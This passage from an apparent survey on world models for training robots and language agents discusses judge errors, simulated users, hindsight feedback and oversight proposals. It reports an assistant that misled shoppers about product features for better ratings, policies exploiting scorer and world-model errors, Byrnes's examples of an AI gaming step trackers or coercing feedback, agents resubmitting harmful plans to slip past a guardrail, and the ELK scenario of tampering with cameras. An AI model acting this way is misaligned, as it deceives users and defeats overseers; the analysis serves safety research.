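| World model | What each point stands for | Number of points | Attempts per point | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM (Tu and colleagues) | One policy | 6 | 90 | Real robots | 0.98 |
| PrimeSim (Davies and colleagues) | One policy | 8 | 300 | Physics simulator | 0.99 |
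| DreamTrue | One policy on one task, in one visual setting | 24 | 10 | Physics simulator | 0.96 |
| Best of five (Scardecchia and Yang) | One policy on one task | 51 | 30 | Real robots, published rates | 0.62 |

The first two rows benefit from averaging over many tasks, which lets errors on single tasks cancel. The last row is stricter because it requires the right success rate for each policy on each task. A world model could rank policies well overall and still poorly predict which tasks a policy can do.

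Correlations based on only a few policies are also uncertain. For six policies and an r of 0.98, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. A random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six.

When the reference is a physics simulator, the simulator has its own gap with reality. If its success rates correlated with those of real robots at 0.8, an invented figure, a world model that correlates with the simulator at 0.99 could correlate with reality anywhere from 0.71 to 0.88. The comparison model in PrimeSim correlates with the simulator at 0.91, so on the same assumption its correlation with reality could be as low as 0.48. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that PrimeSim can replace a simulator for improving policies on physical robots.

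### Errors by the judge

A success rate measured in a world model also depends on how the videos are judged. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and checked it on 48 human-labeled recordings of real robots. It correctly identified all 24 successes but also labeled 6 of the 24 failures as successes.

If the judge passes a quarter of all failures, a policy with a true success rate s gets a score of

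$$0.25+0.75\,s$$

even when every predicted video is perfect. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 40%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 85%. The judge alone can therefore produce the familiar pattern in which a world model seems to overrate weak policies most. Since the formula is a straight line, it changes neither the ranking nor the Pearson correlation, so a study that reports only correlations would not reveal it. (With 24 failures, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.)

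This holds only if the judge makes the same proportion of mistakes for every policy. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts would move toward the kinds of failure that the judge marks as successes, as happened with the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer. The proportion of mistakes would then rise above a quarter for that policy and stay the same for the others, which could change the ranking.

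### Failing for the wrong reason

Even a world model that predicts the right success rate for every policy can be wrong about why attempts fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this error. They had policies react to the predicted images and compared the results with runs in LIBERO, in RoboTwin and on a real G1 humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes. In one case, the real robot grasped a piece of cloth and dropped it, but in the predicted video it tried to pick up the basket. Both attempts count as failures, so comparing success rates would miss the error.

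Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into planning errors, such as going for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. They compared how often each type occurred in reality and in the world model. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 50 attempts in both. In reality, 15 of the failures are execution errors and 5 are planning errors, but in the model these counts are reversed. The success rates match, but the frequency of each error type is off by 10 attempts in 50, so the average error is 20 percentage points.

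On RoboTwin, the seven world models had average errors of this kind between 15.9 and 33.5 points. The models, including the one that tracked overall success best, were also poor at predicting the stage of the task at which different policies tend to fail.

Such mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation. A developer choosing between two policies can ignore how the loser failed, but a policy practicing in the world model learns to avoid the failures it meets there. If it keeps reaching for the basket in the model when its real problem is dropping the cloth, it will learn not to reach for the basket and will still drop the cloth.

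In a third test, Zhang and colleagues searched the simulators for small scene changes that reduced a policy's success, such as moving the basket slightly further away. They then checked whether the world models showed the same drop. In RoboTwin, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop. A developer relying on such a model could wrongly conclude that a policy copes with a moved basket.

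All these pairs had a real drop, so the test was much more likely to detect when a model understated a change than when it predicted one that didn't happen. But the size of the effect fits what Xu and colleagues found with pairs of working and failing action sequences.

### From evaluating policies to training them

A world model that passes all of these tests may still be unsafe to train a policy on. As with the Gemini policies, none of the policies in these comparisons had trained against the model, so its errors on them are roughly a random sample. Training selects for policies with high scores, and a policy can score high because it is good or because the model's estimate is too high.

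A simple calculation shows how much the search itself matters. PrimeSim's mean absolute gap was 2.8 points. If its errors follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Now suppose a developer has many policies that are all equally good, with independent errors, and picks the one with the highest score in the model:

| Policies to choose from | Expected overestimate for the winner |
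|---|---|
| 8 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points |
| 1,000,000 | 17 points |

The model is equally accurate in every row. The only harm to the developer here is a wrong estimate, because all the policies are equally good. More serious harm begins when a policy can raise its score by giving up actual success. Training also finds high-scoring policies more efficiently than picking at random, because each update moves the policy in the direction that raises the score.

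Training also relies on a different kind of accuracy. To rank eight policies whose success rates range from 29% to 85%, a world model has to get large differences right. A training update compares attempts by one policy that differ only slightly, so the model has to predict, for example, how closing the gripper a moment later changes the outcome. A model can evidently rank policies almost perfectly and still predict the effects of single movements with mediocre precision. Davies and colleagues also ran a version of PrimeSim through WorldSimProbe, a set of tests for robot world models. It beat five other models on four of the five groups of tests. On the fifth, which measures how well a model reproduces the effects of small and large changes to an action, it scored 70.2 and the best model scored 77.0.

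Tu and colleagues tried a mild form of optimization against HF-WM, after training it further on recordings from LIBERO. At each decision, a policy proposed four possible movements and HF-WM predicted a short video of each. Robometer, the learned scorer that had confused the drawers, scored the videos, and the robot carried out the movement whose video scored best. Success on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain was small, even though success rates in HF-WM had correlated with real ones at 0.98. The two figures come from different settings, and the scorer or the four proposals may have limited the gain. Still, the correlation alone would have been a poor guide to how much a policy could gain from HF-WM's predictions.

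Validating a world model as an evaluator means checking whether it judges existing policies correctly. A world model used to provide a training signal must also correctly judge the new policies that training will produce because the model rates them highly.

### A stronger test

The direct way to validate a training signal is to optimize against it and see what happens in reality at each stage. Such a test could work as follows:

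1. Train a policy inside the frozen world model and save a copy at regular intervals, continuing well past the point where a developer would normally stop.
2. Run each copy from the same starting positions in the world model and in reality.
3. Plot both success rates against the amount of training, or against the KL divergence from the starting policy.
4. Repeat the whole process several times, because a policy may find an exploit in one run and miss it in another.

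The signal holds up as long as the score in the world model and real success rise together as optimization gets stronger. Its limit is the point where the score keeps rising but real success levels off or falls. The over-optimization curves for reward models come from this kind of experiment, with a larger model substituted for reality.

People should also judge some of the predicted videos to find out whether the scorer or the world model is wrong. If the scorer reported a success but people see a failure, the scorer is wrong. If people also see a success but the real robot fails, the world model is wrong. The developer must not use the real results to decide when to stop training or, as in Kieto's battle game, which version to keep, because the results would then become part of the training signal and no longer be an independent check.

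The test requires many attempts on physical robots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 300 attempts with each of the two policies. Five stages would take 1,500 attempts, and repeating the training three times would take 4,500. Tu and colleagues used 540. Starting every policy from the same positions reduces the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty then affect every policy equally.

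Of the four comparisons above, PrimeSim comes closest to such a test. Davies and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside the world model, with a reward from an image classifier, and measured success before and after:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in LIBERO | 61.7% | 73.2% | +11.5 points |
| Success in PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% | +11.8 points |

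If the policy had exploited PrimeSim, its score would have risen much more in PrimeSim than in the reference simulator. The two rises are almost equal, so the policy improved without noticeably exploiting PrimeSim. But the comparison covers only two stages of one deliberately short training run, and its reference is another simulator. It can't show whether training for 2,000 steps would have been safe.

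There is reason to check, because scores in the world model stopped tracking real success in longer runs elsewhere, both in Kieto's game and with WoVR before its refit. Both experiments used a fast simulator as the reference, which made it practical to test many versions of a policy.

Every measure of the reality gap also requires a real success rate, s_i, which can't be measured for work that nobody can judge even afterwards. A developer could then test the world model and its scorer only on easier tasks with known answers, and would have to assume that the errors stay small on harder ones.

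## Language agents trained on simulated software and simulated people

A language agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as clicking a link, searching a database or replying to a customer. Almost everything it sees and does is text, so another language model can stand in for the software and people it deals with. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this stand-in a text world model. It reads the current situation and the agent's action, then writes what would happen next.

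### How a language model plays the environment

Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's order. In ordinary use, it sends a cancel command to the shop's system and reads the reply. In simulated training, the command goes to the text world model instead, along with everything that has happened so far. The model writes the reply that the shop's software would have given, perhaps an error because the order has already shipped. The agent reads this and chooses its next command. At the end, a scorer decides whether the task succeeded.

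Developers train language agents on simulated software because real websites are slow, keep changing, and often can't be reset. An agent that deletes the wrong record in real software also can't undo it.

Text is harder to check than video in some ways. Many differently worded replies could be correct, and the right one often depends on facts the model can't access, such as what is in stock. Li and colleagues report one-step accuracy of about 99% in tightly structured text games, but they also describe "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores situations the model never saw in training and the model's replies stop resembling those of any real system. One remedy is to have a language model write a program or database once and then have a computer run it, so that a deleted order, for example, stays deleted. This works only where someone can express the rules as code.

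### DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, which trains language agents inside a text world model with 8 billion parameters. At each step, the model receives the task, the history and a few similar steps from a store of past attempts. It generates written reasoning about what the action would do, then predicts the next situation and the reward. It works with simplified text, such as a list of the buttons and products on a page, and leaves out the underlying code.

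The same model generates new practice tasks by modifying old ones. It picks tasks on which the agent's results vary most, because the agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half.

Chen and colleagues compared training with DreamGym to running the same training algorithms in the original environments: WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebArena-Lite (working copies of complex websites). The table shows average success in the original environments across three starting models, all trained with one of the two algorithms.

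| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Practice in the text world model was nearly as good as real practice on WebShop and somewhat worse on ALFWorld. When followed by a short period of real practice, it beat training that used 16 times as many real steps. The zero in the second row slightly understates the use of real steps, since the world model learned from recorded steps in these environments. The environments are benchmark software, so the results show transfer to the original software rather than to the live web.

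The WebArena-Lite result is weaker than it may sound. The paper's text reports a success rate above 30%, but its results table shows 9% to 15% for agents trained only in DreamGym. Ordinary training hardly worked on WebArena-Lite, partly because the websites are hard to reset, so DreamGym was compared against a low baseline.

Chen and colleagues argue that practice data must be varied, informative and right about cause and effect, but need not be fully realistic. Their tests give this some support. On WebShop, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% without the written reasoning and to 57.3% without the invented tasks.

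### Invented worlds and search results

A larger successor, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), was trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. In one experiment, the Qwen Team used it to simulate 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, files and scheduling. Training an agent on these tasks raised its scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain came from the world model's special training.

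In a second experiment, where the agent had to use outside tools, plain simulation helped little. One benchmark score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 and the other rose from 21.5 to 24.6. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, including which errors to produce, which results to hold back and what the final state should be. The scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8. The team concludes that the plain simulator had too little information about the software's hidden state to respond faithfully. But the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of harder tasks from that of more faithful responses.

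A world model that simulates a search engine may write plausible but false results, and the agent may retain them as facts after training, a risk that robots don't face. The Qwen Team avoided this by setting the practice searches in a fictional world, such as one where 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. The agent has to search because it can't answer from memory, and it can't confuse the invented facts with real ones. The world model only has to keep its invented facts consistent and simulate accurately how searching works. Agents trained with simulated search scored 50.3% on real search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine.

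*Fara-1.5* (2026) found similar transfer for agents that operate a web browser. Practice on synthetic sites modeled on Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face improved performance on the live sites.

### Rewarding predictions that match what happened

An agent can also learn to predict the results of its own actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) adds this as a stage before ordinary training. The agent first attempts tasks in the environment and records every step. Then, given the recorded history and the action it took, it reasons in writing and predicts the next observation, ŝ, which the method compares with the real one, s.

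The comparison uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With E for the embedding, the distance between the two texts is

$$d(\hat s,s)=1-\cos\big(E(\hat s),E(s)\big)$$

The reward is 1 if the distance is below a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to judge whether the task succeeded, so in this stage the agent learns what its actions do but not which results are good.

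The table shows success on ALFWorld and on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by using tools and chatting with a customer.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Copying the next observation word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Predictions scored by a language model, partial credit | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Predictions scored by a language model, yes or no | 14.5% | 31.3% |
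| Predictions scored by embedding distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task success only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Embedding distance, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict was useful both alone and as preparation. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, although the reward did not include them. A control group rewarded only for using the right format barely improved, so the gains came from the predictions.

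The language-model judge had access to the true observation but still gave high scores to some answers that exploited its scoring. Because the judge reads the whole prediction, features unrelated to the match can affect its score. The embedding distance is a fixed calculation, and its all-or-nothing reward gives the policy no reason to keep changing an answer that already passes. This explanation fits the results, but the yes-or-no judge also did badly, so the form of the reward can't fully account for the difference.

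Embedding distance can miss small differences that matter. If a long predicted page shows "payment accepted" and the real page is identical except that it shows "payment declined", the prediction could easily pass the threshold. The method would then reward a prediction that gets the payment's outcome wrong, much as image scores can overlook whether a robot dropped the cube.

### Simulated customers make the job easier

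The customer in τ²-Bench is a language model too. Many benchmarks and training systems simulate users this way because real people are slow and expensive. But *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were still scarce.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran one of the largest comparisons of human and simulated customers. They took 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark, and had 451 people play the customers. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

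The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all the details at once, while a real customer might start by only asking for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Real customers also complained when the agent made a mistake, while the models usually just tried another approach.

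More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of resemblance into a score out of 100. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told a model how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

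Simulated customers were also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one, also differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

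It is unclear whether the people or the benchmark's checks were right in those cases. Some of the checks are known to be faulty. But a customer may also be satisfied because the agent said it had changed a booking, when the database shows that it hadn't. The people in this study were also playing a role, with no real trip at stake.

### Do assistants trained on simulated users serve people worse?

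A simulator that overstates an agent's performance in a test could still be good enough to train on. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training several copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. Some practiced with a language model instructed to play a user, and one with a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. Language models scored the conversations during training.

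The team then tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Finally, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the untrained assistant.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
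| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model with a persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Larger model fine-tuned on real users | 75.0% | not tested |

Training with the role-playing user made the assistant no better for people, though not noticeably worse. Yet the assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. With the fine-tuned user, which was vaguer and held back more information, it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that user.

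A larger model brought a clear benefit when it was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing. A more capable model writes more fluently, but fluency doesn't make it more like a person. Fine-tuning gives it real behavior to imitate. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where the answer depends less on how the conversation goes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on real conversations, scored only 62.0 for resemblance. The model often failed to follow the detailed instructions of a customer-service task, for example by introducing itself as the agent. Suh and colleagues instead studied open conversation, where a user needs only a rough aim. Real data may therefore be necessary for a useful simulated user but not sufficient when the task is complicated.

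An assistant might also adapt to the quirks of one simulated user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reported weak evidence of this early in training, when each of two agents did better with the simulated user it had trained with. The pattern disappeared later, and the differences were small enough to be noise.

### Why people are harder to simulate than physics

People respond both to what a policy says and to the opinion they have formed of it. After one confident mistake, a customer may check everything the agent says or ask for a human. A simulator has to predict those reactions for a policy that no one has interacted with yet. Ace's table-tennis opponents also adapted to the robot, but the physics of the ball stayed the same no matter who hit it, and the rules still determined who won the point.

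People's habits also change over time. The fine-tuned user learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As assistants improve, people bring them harder requests and explain less. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with a second simulated user, fitted to conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. In this test, the assistant trained on the first fine-tuned user still did best. But they warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. Refitting addresses a similar problem for robots.

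The third difficulty is that people sometimes approve of things that don't benefit them. Even a perfect simulation of their behavior would not solve this. The reward models described earlier have this problem because they learn from approval. Any simulated user that rates its own conversation has it too.

### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to separate approval of an assistant's advice from its benefit by asking for feedback later. Evaluators usually rate advice right after reading it, so they have to guess how things will turn out. In RLHS, a world model first simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating.

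In simplified form, the two methods reward different averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

U(s) is how well the user ends up if the state of the world is s. The first average draws s from b, the evaluator's beliefs after the conversation, while the second draws it from P, the world model's prediction. The assistant can raise the first average just by changing b. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K screen a customer needs, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so the purchase is worth −0.6 on average. If the assistant convinces the evaluator that the chance is 90%, the first average becomes 0.8, while the second stays at −0.6.

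This works even if P is inaccurate, provided that the world model doesn't take the assistant's claims as evidence. The assistant then gains nothing by making false claims to the evaluator. But RLHS doesn't protect against model exploitation, in which the assistant could still gain from the world model's errors. For example, if P wrongly predicts that people are happy with a certain brand, training will favor recommending that brand.

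Liang and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. The language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. They then had 200 people shop with the assistants in ten scenarios. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and rated the service again, and they could return the product.

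| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. On average, the first assistant's customers would therefore have been better off buying nothing, but they were just as satisfied as the others before they learned the outcome. In one example, none of the televisions had an 8K screen, but the first assistant said that two did, while the second correctly said that none did.

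The study is strong evidence that immediate approval can mislead and that simulating consequences can correct the error. But the task was unusually favorable to hindsight. Each product had a table of true features, so simulating the outcome took little more than looking up the answer. The researchers had also defined what counted as a good purchase. Medical or career advice would require a forecast over years, and hindsight wouldn't help a driver who still can't tell afterward whether a car repair was necessary.

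### Do these gaps explain uneven AI abilities?

*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), starts by contrasting walking with hammering. Robots can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays still. Hammering depends on forces between the hand and the hammer, and a small error in simulating them can teach a technique that fails in reality.

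Lee applies this to office work. Programs run by exact rules, and the proof checker Lean can verify proofs, so AI systems can practice coding and mathematics in almost the same conditions they will be used in. This helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in both fields. Most other professions involve people and the wider world, which Lee calls "almost impossible to simulate". Lee therefore doubts many people's expectation that AI will massively disrupt those professions in 2027 or 2028.

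The results with role-playing customers support Lee's argument, since agents looked better with them than they really were, and an assistant trained with them learned nothing that people valued. The best evidence against it, from the same study by Suh and colleagues, is that fine-tuning on real conversations produced a simulated user good enough to train with. Such a user doesn't have to be a faithful copy of a person to be useful. The larger version worked even better, and companies with popular chatbots have far more conversations to learn from. But a 58% win rate is a modest gain for a small assistant on short writing tasks, and it measures what people preferred rather than whether they benefited.

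Yang instead blames the time and resources each attempt takes. In machine-learning engineering, experiments run on computers, so an agent can practice under the conditions it will work in, but each attempt is slow. Lee's account would therefore predict fast progress there, while Yang's would predict slow progress. Yang proposes practice in a learned world model, but this can work only where the gap that worries Lee, between practice and working conditions, is small.

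Both accounts leave out part of what makes mathematics easy to train on. Lean reproduces the conditions of the work and also correctly checks whether a proof is valid. Writing a short story in one go involves no software or customer, yet training against learned judges still went wrong there. Lee could reply that a perfect simulation of readers would include their verdicts. But in the shopping study, even real people's verdicts, given before they learned the outcome, did not distinguish the assistant that misled them from the one that told the truth.

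## What proposals for overseeing advanced AI require of a world model

Until they learned what they had bought, customers in the shopping study were happy with an assistant that had misled them. Proposals for overseeing more capable AI systems try to prevent this kind of mistake. Some replace opinions with measurements, some show people a forecast before anything happens in the real world, and some use one AI system to check another. Nearly all need a model that predicts consequences, but their requirements for that model differ.

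### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human ratings limit what AI systems can learn. An expert who rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake can only guess, and a policy trained on such guesses won't learn a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. They count this report as a *grounded reward* because it describes a consequence of the recipe, even though it comes from a person. Heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels can also serve as grounded rewards.

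The world model has to predict these measurements. Before recommending a gym, for instance, a health assistant would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change. Further training would correct the model whenever the user's data contradicted the forecast, for as long as the assistant was in use.

A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a second network that turns a request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust how much each measurement counts.

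Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such systems could become very capable but expects this way of steering them to fail. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, an AI system can earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A system rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner. Better prediction doesn't help, because an accurate world model would correctly forecast the high step count, which means that F in the earlier formula is right but R is wrong.

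Silver answered this kind of worry on a podcast by saying that if the overall goal is human well-being, a system that began to cause distress would receive that feedback and change what it was optimizing. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the system could then raise its reward by controlling the feedback, for example by forcing people to report that they are happy. If every available combination of measurements is dangerous, a clever way to choose among them doesn't help.

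Byrnes's examples are extreme because they assume a system that can coerce people. Milder cases have already occurred, such as the robot that held its hand in front of the camera. Much depends on whether users notice the harm in time. Someone whose knees hurt from too much running will complain, and the network can then give steps less weight. But the developers choose which measurements the network can use, so if none of them registers sore knees, the user can't ask for a reward that protects their knees.

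### Judging behavior before it happens

Feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late when its first mistake is serious. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, a method that has people judge behavior before it happens. A world model generates short imagined rollouts, people label them, and a reward model is trained on the labels. ReQueST selects rollouts whose predicted reward is very high, very low, or uncertain, as well as rollouts unlike those already labeled. If the reward model overrates a dangerous behavior, a person may therefore see it in a rollout before any robot does it.

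In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with feedback from real people in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects objects. They trained its world model on recordings of people playing safely. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The recordings are also the method's weak point, because a world model trained only on recordings of safe play has to predict the results of unsafe actions, where its coverage is worst. If it shows a cube attached to the gripper after a missed grasp, an attentive person may notice the error. But people will approve of errors that look plausible, and the reward model will learn from that approval. ReQueST makes feedback safer to collect, but it doesn't prevent model exploitation.

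### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for safety guarantees that don't rest on tests alone. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally.

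The proof applies to the world model, so its value in reality depends on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. If the model errs with probability at most ε per step, a policy with a proof covering n steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This resembles the overlap argument behind the simulation lemma. With ε at 0.1%, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an ε of about 0.001%, and someone has to establish that ε is that small.

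The rule also doesn't cover mistakes outside the model's predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026; a different Yu from MOPO's), a survey, lists errors in observation, memory, evaluation, execution and feedback that can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, the fusion controller made an execution error when it tried to lower the beam power below its minimum.

One advantage of a specification over a reward is that a policy can satisfy it completely, which gives training a point at which to stop. This matters because the reversed pairs of the inversion theorem are most dangerous when training keeps pushing a score higher. But a developer who discards policies until one passes the verifier is still selecting partly for errors in the world model.

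Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
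| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The video models that trained robots and cars are at level 1. Engineers can write much better models by hand for airplane controllers, where they know the operating conditions well. Nobody has such a model of an economy or an election, and physics alone wouldn't provide one. Even the toxicity of a molecule depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physical laws.

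Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and understandable. They propose instead that the world model list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier check that the specification holds in every case. Suppose a pedestrian stands three meters from a delivery robot's path and could move at up to three meters per second. The pedestrian would need at least a second to reach the path, so the robot is safe if it can always stop within that time, whether or not the pedestrian steps out.

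This works because the robot has a safe option whatever the pedestrian does. For an AI system that advises a central bank, the list of possible reactions might include a bank run at every interest rate, so no advice would pass. Shortening the list requires knowing how people behave, which is the knowledge that was missing. The approach therefore looks much more promising for machines that can stop safely than for decisions about society.

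Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such a model could exist inside an AI system, but that would be a level 1 model, which people would still need to turn into something they could audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyze, though so far this is mainly a research vision.

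### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, has developed a version of the level 2 approach. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

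The estimate averages over theories T, weighted by how probable each is given the data D:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

Suppose a theory with 95% probability implies that an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory with 5% probability implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is 2.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the action. A model that kept only the more likely theory would allow it. Calculating the average exactly takes far too much computing power, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate it increasingly well with more training. The average is still too low if none of the theories includes the danger, just as networks trained on the same successful grasps can agree on a false success.

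A predictor without goals has no reason to mislead its users, but an agent could still find the predictor's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of attempts and raising an alarm after repeated rejections would both help.

Wiblin, introducing a 2026 podcast interview with Bengio, says the main practical objection to the original Scientist AI is that it isn't an agent and "the world wants agents". Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Those guarantees would have to hold under optimization, because an agent that chooses the action with the best predicted outcome is optimizing against its predictor.

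Wiblin summarizes the core idea as training AI to model what is true rather than what a person would say or rate highly. This is hard when the people providing the training data can't tell the two apart.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many devices. Its world model, the *predictor*, uses recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. A scorer trained on human judgments rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the highest rating.

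Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. The predictor would forecast this image perfectly, as it was trained to do, and people would approve of what they saw. A better predictor would make this problem worse by helping the search find tampering that works.

More cameras might help, but the search could find ways to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues also don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system learns to defeat them.

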